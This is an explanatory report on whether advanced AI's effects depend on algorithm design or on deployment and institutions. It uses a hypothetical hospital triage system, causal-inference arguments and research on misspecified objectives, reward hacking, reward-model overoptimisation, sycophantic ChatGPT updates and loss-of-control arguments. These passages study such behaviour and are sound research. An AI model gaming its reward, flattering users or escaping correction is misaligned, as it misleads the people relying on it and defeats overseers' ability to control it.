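# Whether the effects of advanced AI depend on algorithm design or on deployment and institutions

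## The claim, the rival accounts and the steps from code to human welfare

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects human welfare when a system's output changes what happens to a person, such as whether she gets treatment in time, what she earns, how safe she is or how much say she keeps over her future. Researchers disagree about what determines these effects. Some emphasize the algorithm, especially the aims a system acquires in training and whether it accepts correction. Others emphasize deployment and institutions, since the same software might help patients in one hospital and hurt them in another, depending on who runs it, who profits and which rules apply.

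Here, *design* means everything a developer sets about a model up to the end of training: the architecture (the layout of its calculations), the training objective, the data, the feedback from people and any written specification of how the model should behave. *Deployment* means how people use the finished model, including its prompts, tools and permissions, monitoring, and the staff and work routines around it. *Institutions* are the laws, markets, ownership rules, organisations and norms within which people build and use AI.

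### The claim that design decides

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), gave an early version of the claim. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He limited this warning to cases where the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before it finishes. He thought an off switch would not remove the danger, because an operator may lack the information to know when to use it. He compared that operator to a patient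 whose muscles work but who falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position.

In *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the Oxford Martin School (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that our fate would depend on machines that surpassed us in general intelligence, much as people's choices now largely settle whether many other species survive. Our one advantage is that we act first, so Bostrom asked whether people could set the initial conditions well enough to survive once such machines exist.

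The computer scientist Stuart Russell blamed what he called the standard model of AI research, which measures success by how well a machine achieves a fixed goal that people have specified. The machine has no reason to protect anything the goal leaves out. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell instead proposed a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Although the book focuses on design, it also calls for tighter governance of AI research.

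Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, made the starkest version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Lawfare quotes their thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". In that wording, the outcome depends on the techniques used and not on who builds the superintelligence.

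Wiener feared that people would put the wrong purpose into a machine, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present methods let anyone put a chosen purpose into one at all.

### Accounts that look past the algorithm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, and they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects depended on how people and organisations took them up. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a "long causal chain" between a gain in capability and its impact on society, with many points where people can intervene. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is "normal"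 as the fundamental question.

In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an extract from their book *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that concentrated business power does its worst damage through the direction it gives technology, which they see as tilting too far towards automation, surveillance, data collection and advertising. Their argument about institutions is therefore also about design. Johnson told MIT News, for *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), that he wants "machine usefulness as a philosophy of design", meaning tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan Management Review, in the interview *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, that sharing the gains in industrial Britain took both new institutions and a change in the direction of technology.

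In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) added structural risk to the two categories that analysts had mostly used, misuse and accident. Misuse means that someone uses a system unethically or maliciously, and an accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives that people face, or when existing incentives push people into dangerous choices about the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but still contested reading, interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended.

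They distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A better-motivated user or a more careful engineer could greatly reduce the danger from misuse or accidents, but would leave a structural risk roughly the same. For example, an AI that helped one state track another's missiles and submarines could push even defensively minded governments to strike early in a crisis, and one engineer's diligence would not remove that pressure.

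Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, because it looked at first like a plain accident. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. One crash can therefore fall into more than one category of risk, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay, explicitly treats the structural category as overlapping with accident and misuse.

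### From an objective to a learned behaviour

To follow the causal chain, suppose a hospital wants a computer to do triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. A developer offers a system that questions each patient in ordinary language, reads the chart and gives an urgency score from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). This system is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary.

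The developer begins with an objective and data. The objective can't simply be "find the people who need help soonest", because that doesn't specify anything to measure. So the developer picks a measurable stand-in, which engineers call a proxy objective, such as whether a patient in the hospital's old records reached intensive care within a day. But if a doctor wrongly sent a patient home and the patient died there, this proxy would count the case as not urgent.

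Then comes training. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights which together determine what output follows from what input. 3Blue1Brown, a site that teaches mathematics through animation, explains the procedure with a network that recognises handwritten digits: the weights start out random, the network performs horribly, and a cost function measures how horribly. The triage developer would more likely start from a language model, a network that has already learned to predict text, but the adjustment works the same way. Suppose the records show that a patient did need intensive care, which the developer codes as 1, and the network puts out 0.2. A common measure of the error is the squared gap, (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. For every weight *w*, software works out how the error *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small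 step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the size of the step, which the developer chooses. On the next pass the network might output 0.21. The software repeats this many times over all the records, a procedure called gradient descent.

Unlike that method, *reinforcement learning* doesn't need an answer key. The system tries an action, a rule or a judge returns a number called the reward, and training changes the weights so that actions which earned high rewards become more likely. In 1960, Wiener described a similar early program that played draughts (checkers). Between games, it calculated which weighting of its factors best matched the games it had won, then used that weighting in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer.

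Unlike a game of draughts, a conversation with a frightened patient has no winner, so developers often base the reward on people's judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the triage case, nurses would read pairs of conversations and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network to predict the nurses' choices and uses its predictions as the reward for training the triage model. The nurses' habits and fatigue therefore enter the design along with their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that training can prevent misuse, grant in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that training of this general kind has reduced harmful and biased outputs and helped to make language models commercially usable.

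A hand-written triage program has a line that handles chest pain in patients over fifty, which someone could find and change, but the trained model has no such line. Edmonds, in *Chapter on Machine Learning*, a university teaching text, remarks that people design these algorithms without telling the computer what to do, or even understanding what it does. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish more sharply between the readable code that engineers write, which adjusts the numbers, and the AI, which is the numbers themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the shift from writing rules to training as progress, since a programmer who once had to devise the logic for each new task now only has to collect examples. Both descriptions are accurate. Engineers still have a great deal of influence over the result, but all of it is indirect. An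 engineer who finds that the triage model underrates quiet patients can change the data or the reward, train again, and then test whether the fault has gone and what else has shifted.

Training produces learned behaviour that can differ from what the developer's tests suggested. The nearest real case to the triage example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software supplier, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave physicians far too many false alerts. Its training inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already recognised. Choosing that input was a design mistake, and it caused harm when hospitals used the tool.

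### From the model to the patient

A finished model does nothing until someone builds it into a product and decides what it may access and do. The hospital could let the triage system only show its score to a nurse, let it reorder the queue, or let it send patients home. The weights are identical in all three versions, but the harm a wrong score can do differs greatly. For this step, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from computer security the rule of "least privilege", under which a system gets access only to what its task requires.

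The organisation then has to fit the product into its working day, and may fail. It might require a nurse to approve every score as a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of such rules because they expect the human either to approve scores without scrutiny or to lose out to a less safe competitor who skips the check. Whether the nurse can overrule the machine depends on how many patients are waiting and what happens to her when she is wrong.

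Nothing happens to the patient until the last step, when she sees a doctor sooner or later than she otherwise would have, and recovers or doesn't. Even a perfect score helps her little if every bed is full. The system also affects people who never speak to it, such as the nurse whose job changes and the taxpayer who covers the bill.

This one system can create all three kinds of risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. If an administrator quietly has it rank uninsured patients lower, that is misuse. If it gives a 4 to a woman whose heart attack doesn't look like the ones in the records, that is an accident. If every hospital in a city cuts its triage nurses because the others have done so and its budget is now based on the cuts, the risk is structural, and one scrupulous hospital would barely change it.

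The rival accounts focus on different parts of this chain. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the stages run from methods and capabilities through products and early adoption to wider adaptation, so everything from the choice of objective to the learned behaviour falls within the first stage. Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate mostly on that stage because they expect a sufficiently capable system to escape any controls people add later.

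### What counts as aligned

People who hold that algorithm design determines the effects of advanced AI usually say that the goal is an "aligned" system, but Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, found three different ideals behind that word. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its developers intended. Others judge the deployed system in its social setting, so a recommendation feed that maximises clicks exactly as its owners wish can still count as misaligned if it sets its users against each other. The third ideal comes from research on very advanced AI in the mid-2010s, where the phrase "AI alignment" originated, and concerns what such a system would optimise for and whether that would lead it to take over.

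The social usage defines every harm in use as misalignment, which makes it impossible to ask whether design or deployment produced a harm. This report therefore uses *alignment* more narrowly, to mean agreement between a system's behaviour and a target that someone fixed in advance, such as the intentions of its developer or user. Misalignment is departure from that target. Narayanan and Kapoor define it in nearly the same way.

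In this sense, a triage system that follows an order to favour insured patients is aligned with the hospital, even if patients die as a result. A system that ignored the order and ranked everyone by need would be misaligned with the hospital but better for most of the patients waiting, though whether hospital software should disobey hospitals is a separate question. A harmful outcome therefore doesn't prove misalignment, and knowing that a system is aligned with whoever gives the orders is little help in predicting who will benefit.

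### Border cases

Some parts of an AI system are hard to classify as either design or deployment. The most common is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The hospital's prompt might read "never advise a patient to go home". A prompt like this can change the model's behaviour a great deal, and the developer often writes it. This report counts it as deployment because anyone with access can rewrite it in a minute without changing the model's weights. The same instruction counts as design if the developer puts it into a written specification and trains the model to follow it.

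Monitoring also counts as deployment. It includes software that tracks the scores and alerts a nurse when they look odd, and cut-outs that halt the system past some threshold. It is still deployment when the developer supplies the monitor or when the monitor is itself a trained model, though training that model is a separate piece of design. But if the hospital retrains the triage model on its own patients' data, it changes the weights and is a developer for that purpose.

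The software that turns a language model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, is harder to classify as design or deployment. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, claims that the parts of such systems that set goals, plan and execute rely on traditional, interpretable techniques, and so are "crafted, not grown". If that were right, engineers would be able to read the dangerous part of an agent. The claim looks doubtful for current systems, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to plan and use tools, which puts much of the planning into the weights. The harness, meaning the software and instructions that determine what a model sees and can do, still matters. It counts as deployment, while any planning skill the model gained in training counts as design.

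Drawing the line at the end of training separates steps in the chain, so the same people can work on both sides of it. The Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake worked for the company developing the car, but they changed a setting on a system that could already detect the pedestrian. By this rule, their decision counts as part of deployment, and the pressure that produced it counts as institutional.

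## What it means for an outcome to depend on design

The claim that AI's effects depend on algorithm design can mean at least four things. It can mean that good design is necessary, so that no hospital, law or market can get a good outcome from a badly designed system. It can mean that good design is sufficient, so that a well-designed system does good wherever people use it. It can be a statistical claim that differences in design explain most of the observed differences in outcome. Or it can be practical advice that design is the factor most worth changing. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

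Yudkowsky and Soares make the necessity claim about superintelligence, since they expect current techniques to end in disaster whoever uses them. They need not think that a well-designed superintelligence would do good whoever controlled it. Their institute wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes this to imply that development could then safely resume, which comes close to a sufficiency claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for looking at deployment is largely about where people can usefully intervene. Someone could accept that sound design is necessary and still think the next million dollars would be better spent on hospital purchasing rules.

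Epidemiologists have worked with these distinctions for decades, mostly using a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. Drinking contaminated water isn't enough to give someone cholera. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that it is still necessary if every combination of factors that produces the disease includes it. Many real causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. According to *Educational note*, smoking and oral contraceptives may together contribute to a younger woman's heart attack, while an older man may have a heart attack without either.

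The percentages of an outcome attributed to different causes do not have to add up to 100%. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. The lamp will not light if any one of these is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. Similarly, even if institutions were responsible for 80% of the harm from AI, design could be responsible for more than 20%.

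### An illustration in which design has no fixed share

Suppose hospitals adopt triage software and someone scores their patients' welfare from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented. Institutions count as strong if nurses have the time and authority to overrule the software and the hospital pays for any mistakes.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Poor design | 10 | 40 |
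| Good design | 30 | 90 |

Better design adds 20 points where institutions are weak and 50 where they are strong. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. A hospital that goes from the worst cell to the best gains 80 points, but the share attributed to design depends on the order of the changes. If the hospital improves its software first, design accounts for 20 points, or 25% of the gain. If it improves its institutions first, design accounts for 50, or about 63%.

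Whether good design is necessary depends on what score counts as a good outcome. If the threshold is 80, good design and strong institutions are both necessary and neither is sufficient. If it is 25, either one is enough. If it is 35, strong institutions are both necessary and sufficient, and design doesn't affect whether the score reaches the threshold, even though it adds up to 50 points in the same table. Human survival is an unusually clear threshold, so Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is easier to state precisely than most claims about AI's effects on jobs or health.

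### Explaining variation

The second illustration, also invented, removes the interaction. Good design is now worth 50 points and strong institutions 30, whatever the state of the other. Suppose half of all users have the good design and, independently, half have strong institutions. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If a share *p* of users has the better version of a factor worth *d* points, that factor contributes

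$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

Design contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 50² = 625 to the variance and institutions contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 30² = 225, so design accounts for 625/850, or about 74%, of the total.

Now suppose that most of the bad products disappear and 98% of users have the good design. Design's contribution falls to 0.98 × 0.02 × 50² = 49, institutions still contribute 225, and design explains only about 18% of the variation. Anyone with the poor design still loses 50 points. If every developer makes the same fatal mistake, design explains none of the variation, even though it is the reason everyone is doing badly.

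The general argument comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *Annotation* (1974), reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), which he wrote during a dispute over whether genes or environment determine IQ. Lewontin wrote that if two men both lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to divide the credit, but if one man only prepares mortar for the other, it would be ridiculous to divide it by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. To avoid this problem, researchers asked how much of the variation between individuals goes with variation in each factor. Lewontin objected that this was a different question, and that its answer holds only for the population sampled. A factor can account for a small share of the variation because it has little effect or because it hardly varies in that population, and the analysis can't distinguish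 the two.

A large share of variance can also mislead. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that is associated with genetic differences, and Lewontin pointed out that a simple change in the environment might completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 1.0. This is why doctors can treat inborn disorders of metabolism. He also described a chain from genes to skin colour to hiring discrimination to low income. An analysis of variance would count this as heritable "economic success", although the result depends on employers discriminating.

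He wanted the *norm of reaction* instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The hospital table above is a small example. He accepted that analysis of variance can recover real effects when the factors simply add, but he warned against concluding that they do from a study that finds little interaction. For example, if hospitals are spread evenly over the four cells of the hospital table, institutions explain 58% of the variance, design 35% and the interaction only 6%, even though good institutions more than double the benefit of good design.

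Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, argues that critics have taken this too far. He says a non-zero share does make it more likely that a factor is a cause, provided that the factors don't interact strongly or vary together. That seems right, but it only helps to show that a factor matters, not how much the outcome would change if someone altered it. The conditions are also hard to meet for AI. Careful hospitals probably buy carefully designed products, and institutions influence which designs developers build, so a survey could easily credit the software with benefits that come from the hospital.

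### Measured shares for current AI systems

Researchers have recently split the variance in AI agents' test scores between the model, which belongs to design, and the harness around it, which belongs to deployment. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model explained 58% of the variance, the harness 12%, the interaction between them 12%, and chance differences between runs 18%. But on questions about long patient histories, the harness explained more than the model once the comparison was limited to three of the five models, even though the harnesses were the same. This fits Lewontin's point that each factor's share of the variance depends on the sample.

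Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a similar analysis with three models and three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and found that the model explained only 2.65% of the variance and the harness 0.29%. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for medicine, because Wang and colleagues averaged scores over many tasks before splitting the variance, whereas Dan and colleagues used single attempts that either passed or failed. Differences between tasks and between runs therefore made up almost all of the variance in the programming study. Excluding those differences, the model accounts for roughly 80% of the remaining variance in programming and 71% in medicine.

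A third analysis, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), attributes 45.2% of the explained variance to the model, and under 2% to the choice of harness and the wordiness of tool descriptions combined. So the model mattered more than the harness in all three samples. But these studies measure task scores, and none varied staffing, ownership or law, so they provide little evidence about institutions or welfare.

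The averages also don't show how the effect of a harness varies with the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results from a programming benchmark in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Perhaps stronger models need less help, although models that already score well also have less room to improve. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one change of harness widened the gap between two Claude models from one task to three, out of fifteen. The models attempted each task only once, so the change could easily be luck.

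### Which factor to change

The philosopher Robert Northcott extended the argument to practical choices. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with it minus the outcome with some stated alternative, while everything else stays the same:

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)$$

*E* is the outcome, *C*₁ the cause as it is, *C*₀ the alternative and *W* the background conditions. On this definition, the strength of a cause depends on the alternative it is compared with and on the background conditions.

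Northcott describes a hypothetical farm where fertilizer explains about 97% of the variance in plant height and breed explains the rest. If the farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilizers or a full switch to the best breed, the fertilizer adds 3 units of height and the breed adds 5, so she should change the breed. If she can afford either a much better mix or a partial switch of breed, the fertilizer adds 7.5 units and the breed adds 2.5, so she should change the fertilizer.

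The same goes for the hospitals in the first table. If better institutions and better software cost the same, a hospital in the worst cell gets more for its money from institutions (30 points) than from software (20 points). A hospital that already has strong institutions can improve only its software, which gains it 50 points. People also differ in what they can change. A hospital manager usually can't retrain the model, and the model's developer can't hire nurses for the hospital.

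### Calling every harm misalignment

All of this assumes that people can judge a design without knowing its outcome. Großmann argues that discussions of misalignment often don't meet this condition. Even people who define misalignment narrowly, as a departure from what the user intended, can end up applying the word to every harm, because an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. After a disaster, people can nearly always find an intention that the system violated. The claim that misaligned systems cause bad outcomes is then true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

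His solution is to set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, the system would have done what its makers wanted. If transformers later contributed to great harm, a test based on outcomes would then classify the system as misaligned, and it is unclear how many years would have to pass before that classification was final.

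A hospital could apply the remedy by writing down, before it switches the software on, how closely the scores must match those of a panel of senior nurses. If the software meets that standard and patients still die, misalignment isn't the explanation. Design might still be at fault, because the developer may have chosen a bad target, but anyone who wants to make that claim later should have to define a good target in advance.

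The remedy works best for narrow tasks. Großmann doubts that "human values" can serve as a fixed target, since people disagree about them and AI may change them. He also argues that meeting a target would not be enough, partly because aligned agents can do badly together. His test is therefore weakest for the very powerful systems that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

People who blame institutions can make the same mistake. Every harm happens under laws and managers that failed to prevent it, so "institutional failure" can also explain any disaster. They too need to say beforehand which rules and staffing they would consider adequate.

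### What each side should predict

If good design is necessary, strong institutions should not be able to get good results from a badly designed system. The 40 in the first table would have to be close to 10. A hospital that reliably got good results from flawed software would count against the claim, at least for software of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are talking about superhuman systems. They should then expect outside controls to work less well as systems become more capable, and controls that stayed effective would be evidence against their claim.

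If good design is sufficient, the same well-designed model should produce about equally good outcomes everywhere, and the 30 in the table would have to be close to 90. Large differences in welfare between places that run identical weights would show that good design is not sufficient.

If deployment and institutions matter most, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests, changes to permissions, staffing or liability should improve outcomes without retraining the model, and a better model in an unchanged workplace should achieve little. A field experiment that changed only the algorithm and greatly improved people's lives would be evidence against their view. Acemoglu and Johnson should also predict that developers will build different systems when different systems become profitable.

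If the factors interact, the benefit of better design should vary from place to place, and an experiment in one place can't show that variation. A trial that replaces the software in a single hospital measures only one column of the table, so two careful trials in different hospitals could find gains of 20 and 50 points and both be right.

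## How a stated objective turns into unwanted behaviour

Wiener's factory owner told his machine to make bottles but did not specify that someone had to buy them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). She always prefers more of any feature, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. The robot keeps working until its objective is as high as the world allows.

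If this process converges, every feature missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on a feature the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem covers the worse case, in which the robot eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, however low. This happens whichever features she put in the objective, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result holds exactly when the achievable states above any given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. This is usually because of diminishing returns.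 The tenth unit of something is worth less than the first, but to get it the robot gives up units of something else that are becoming more valuable.

For example, suppose a hospital divides a budget of 10 between fast treatment (*x*) and follow-up care (*y*), and the true value to patients is

$$V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$$

The software's objective counts only fast treatment.

| Fast treatment | Follow-up care | Score on the objective | True value |
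|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The score rises throughout. The true value also rises at first, so a manager who checked the early results would conclude that the objective was good. True value can't fall below 3.16 here because follow-up care can't fall below zero. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an omitted feature that can fall much further, such as a hospital's finances when it can keep borrowing. Health systems have made a related mistake with real patients by using the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness.

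### The remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes remove the guaranteed loss. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is also a gain for the person. In the hospital example, this prevents the harm but also any benefit, because follow-up care stays at 8 and fast treatment already uses the other 2. The change is also hard to implement, because the designer has to protect features she didn't manage to list.

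The other remedy is to let the person step in at regular intervals and either change the objective or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot wastes resources, because it might destroy a great deal of follow-up care for a tiny gain in speed, and the safest response to that possibility is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the unmentioned features only what it can use for the others. The person should then name the features that currently give her the most value per unit of resources. At the hospital's starting point, one more unit of budget adds value at a rate of 1/(2√2) = 0.35 if it goes to fast treatment and 1/(2√8) = 0.18 if it goes to follow-up care, so an objective that mentions only fast treatment is a good one at first. At (5, 5) both rates are 0.22, and the hospital should switch the robot off.

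This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with her ability to change its objective. If she can combine both remedies, naming the most and least valuable features and holding the rest fixed, the process converges on the best achievable state.

Even in the theorem's model, how much damage a bad objective does depends on deployment and institutions as well as design. The objective leads to harm without any misuse or carelessness, which seems to support the view that design decides the outcome. But the second remedy leaves each objective as incomplete as before and adds someone who watches the results and has the power to act on them. The hospital decides whether to employ such a person. We can also infer little from the theorem about weak systems, because it describes a machine that optimises all the way to the limit. Most present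 software stops well short of that, and in the hospital example stopping short was fine.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Perhaps a designer could choose an incomplete objective that never leads anywhere bad. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how demanding that requirement is. They compare *policies*, meaning complete rules for what a system does in each situation, by the average total reward *J* that each one earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

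$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement according to the proxy but makes things worse. A proxy is *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists, though it may still rate two policies as equal when one is better.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, that proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though its true value is 1 rather than 2. If she rewards the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while having a lower true value.

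However, this second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective. Another cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true objective. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner would much prefer the second.

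The general theorem is that, if the system may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores all policies equally. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But if the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Language models sample their words from probabilities that training can shift by arbitrarily small amounts, so it would be hard to argue that training restricts them to a short list of policies.

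The theorem rules out a guarantee against reward hacking that comes from the proxy alone, but it does not prove that reward hacking will occur. One bad pair of policies anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. In their example, a policy that solves climate change but scores badly at washing dishes makes the dishwashing reward hackable, though nobody needs to worry about it. Assurance has to come from limiting which policies the system can adopt or how hard it optimises.

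### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Experiments can show how much optimisation is too much. In the triage example, a second network, the reward model, stood in for the nurses during training. To find out when it stops being a good substitute, the developer would have to keep asking nurses about new answers as training went on, which is expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by using a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of those labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models against the proxies. They could check the gold score at any point during optimisation.

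They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the system from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the system gives every answer with the same probability as before, and it grows as the answers shift. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

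$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy diverges from it. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, with a gold score of 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. For this method the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. If the operator generates 60,000 answers, *d* is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 1.16. The extra computing makes the chosen answers worse, even though the proxy scores them higher.

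Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, and more training labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one, although they compared only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often add as a safeguard, worked no better than stopping early.

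Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then makes answers longer than is useful. Fresh labels should reduce this problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each round, would add β*d* log *k* to the final score. They didn't test this, but it agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about repeated correction.

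Of the two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning is part of design because it changes the model's weights, while best-of-*n* sampling is part of deployment. A hospital could use best-of-*n* sampling with a finished model by changing one setting, and could over-optimise without the developer doing anything.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold model instead of a person, so it can't reveal errors in the human judgements themselves. Raters sometimes reward an answer because it pleases them, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But the judge in that work was also a model, GPT-4. Correcting for the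 length of answers didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The newest measurements concern the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They predicted that the best achievable gain would grow roughly as

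$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning resembles a talent search. The best of *N* random candidates improves only very slowly as *N* grows, approximately with the square root of log *N*. Feedback on *M* pairs of answers covers at most 2*M* answers, so the feedback can't support a better choice than the best of those.

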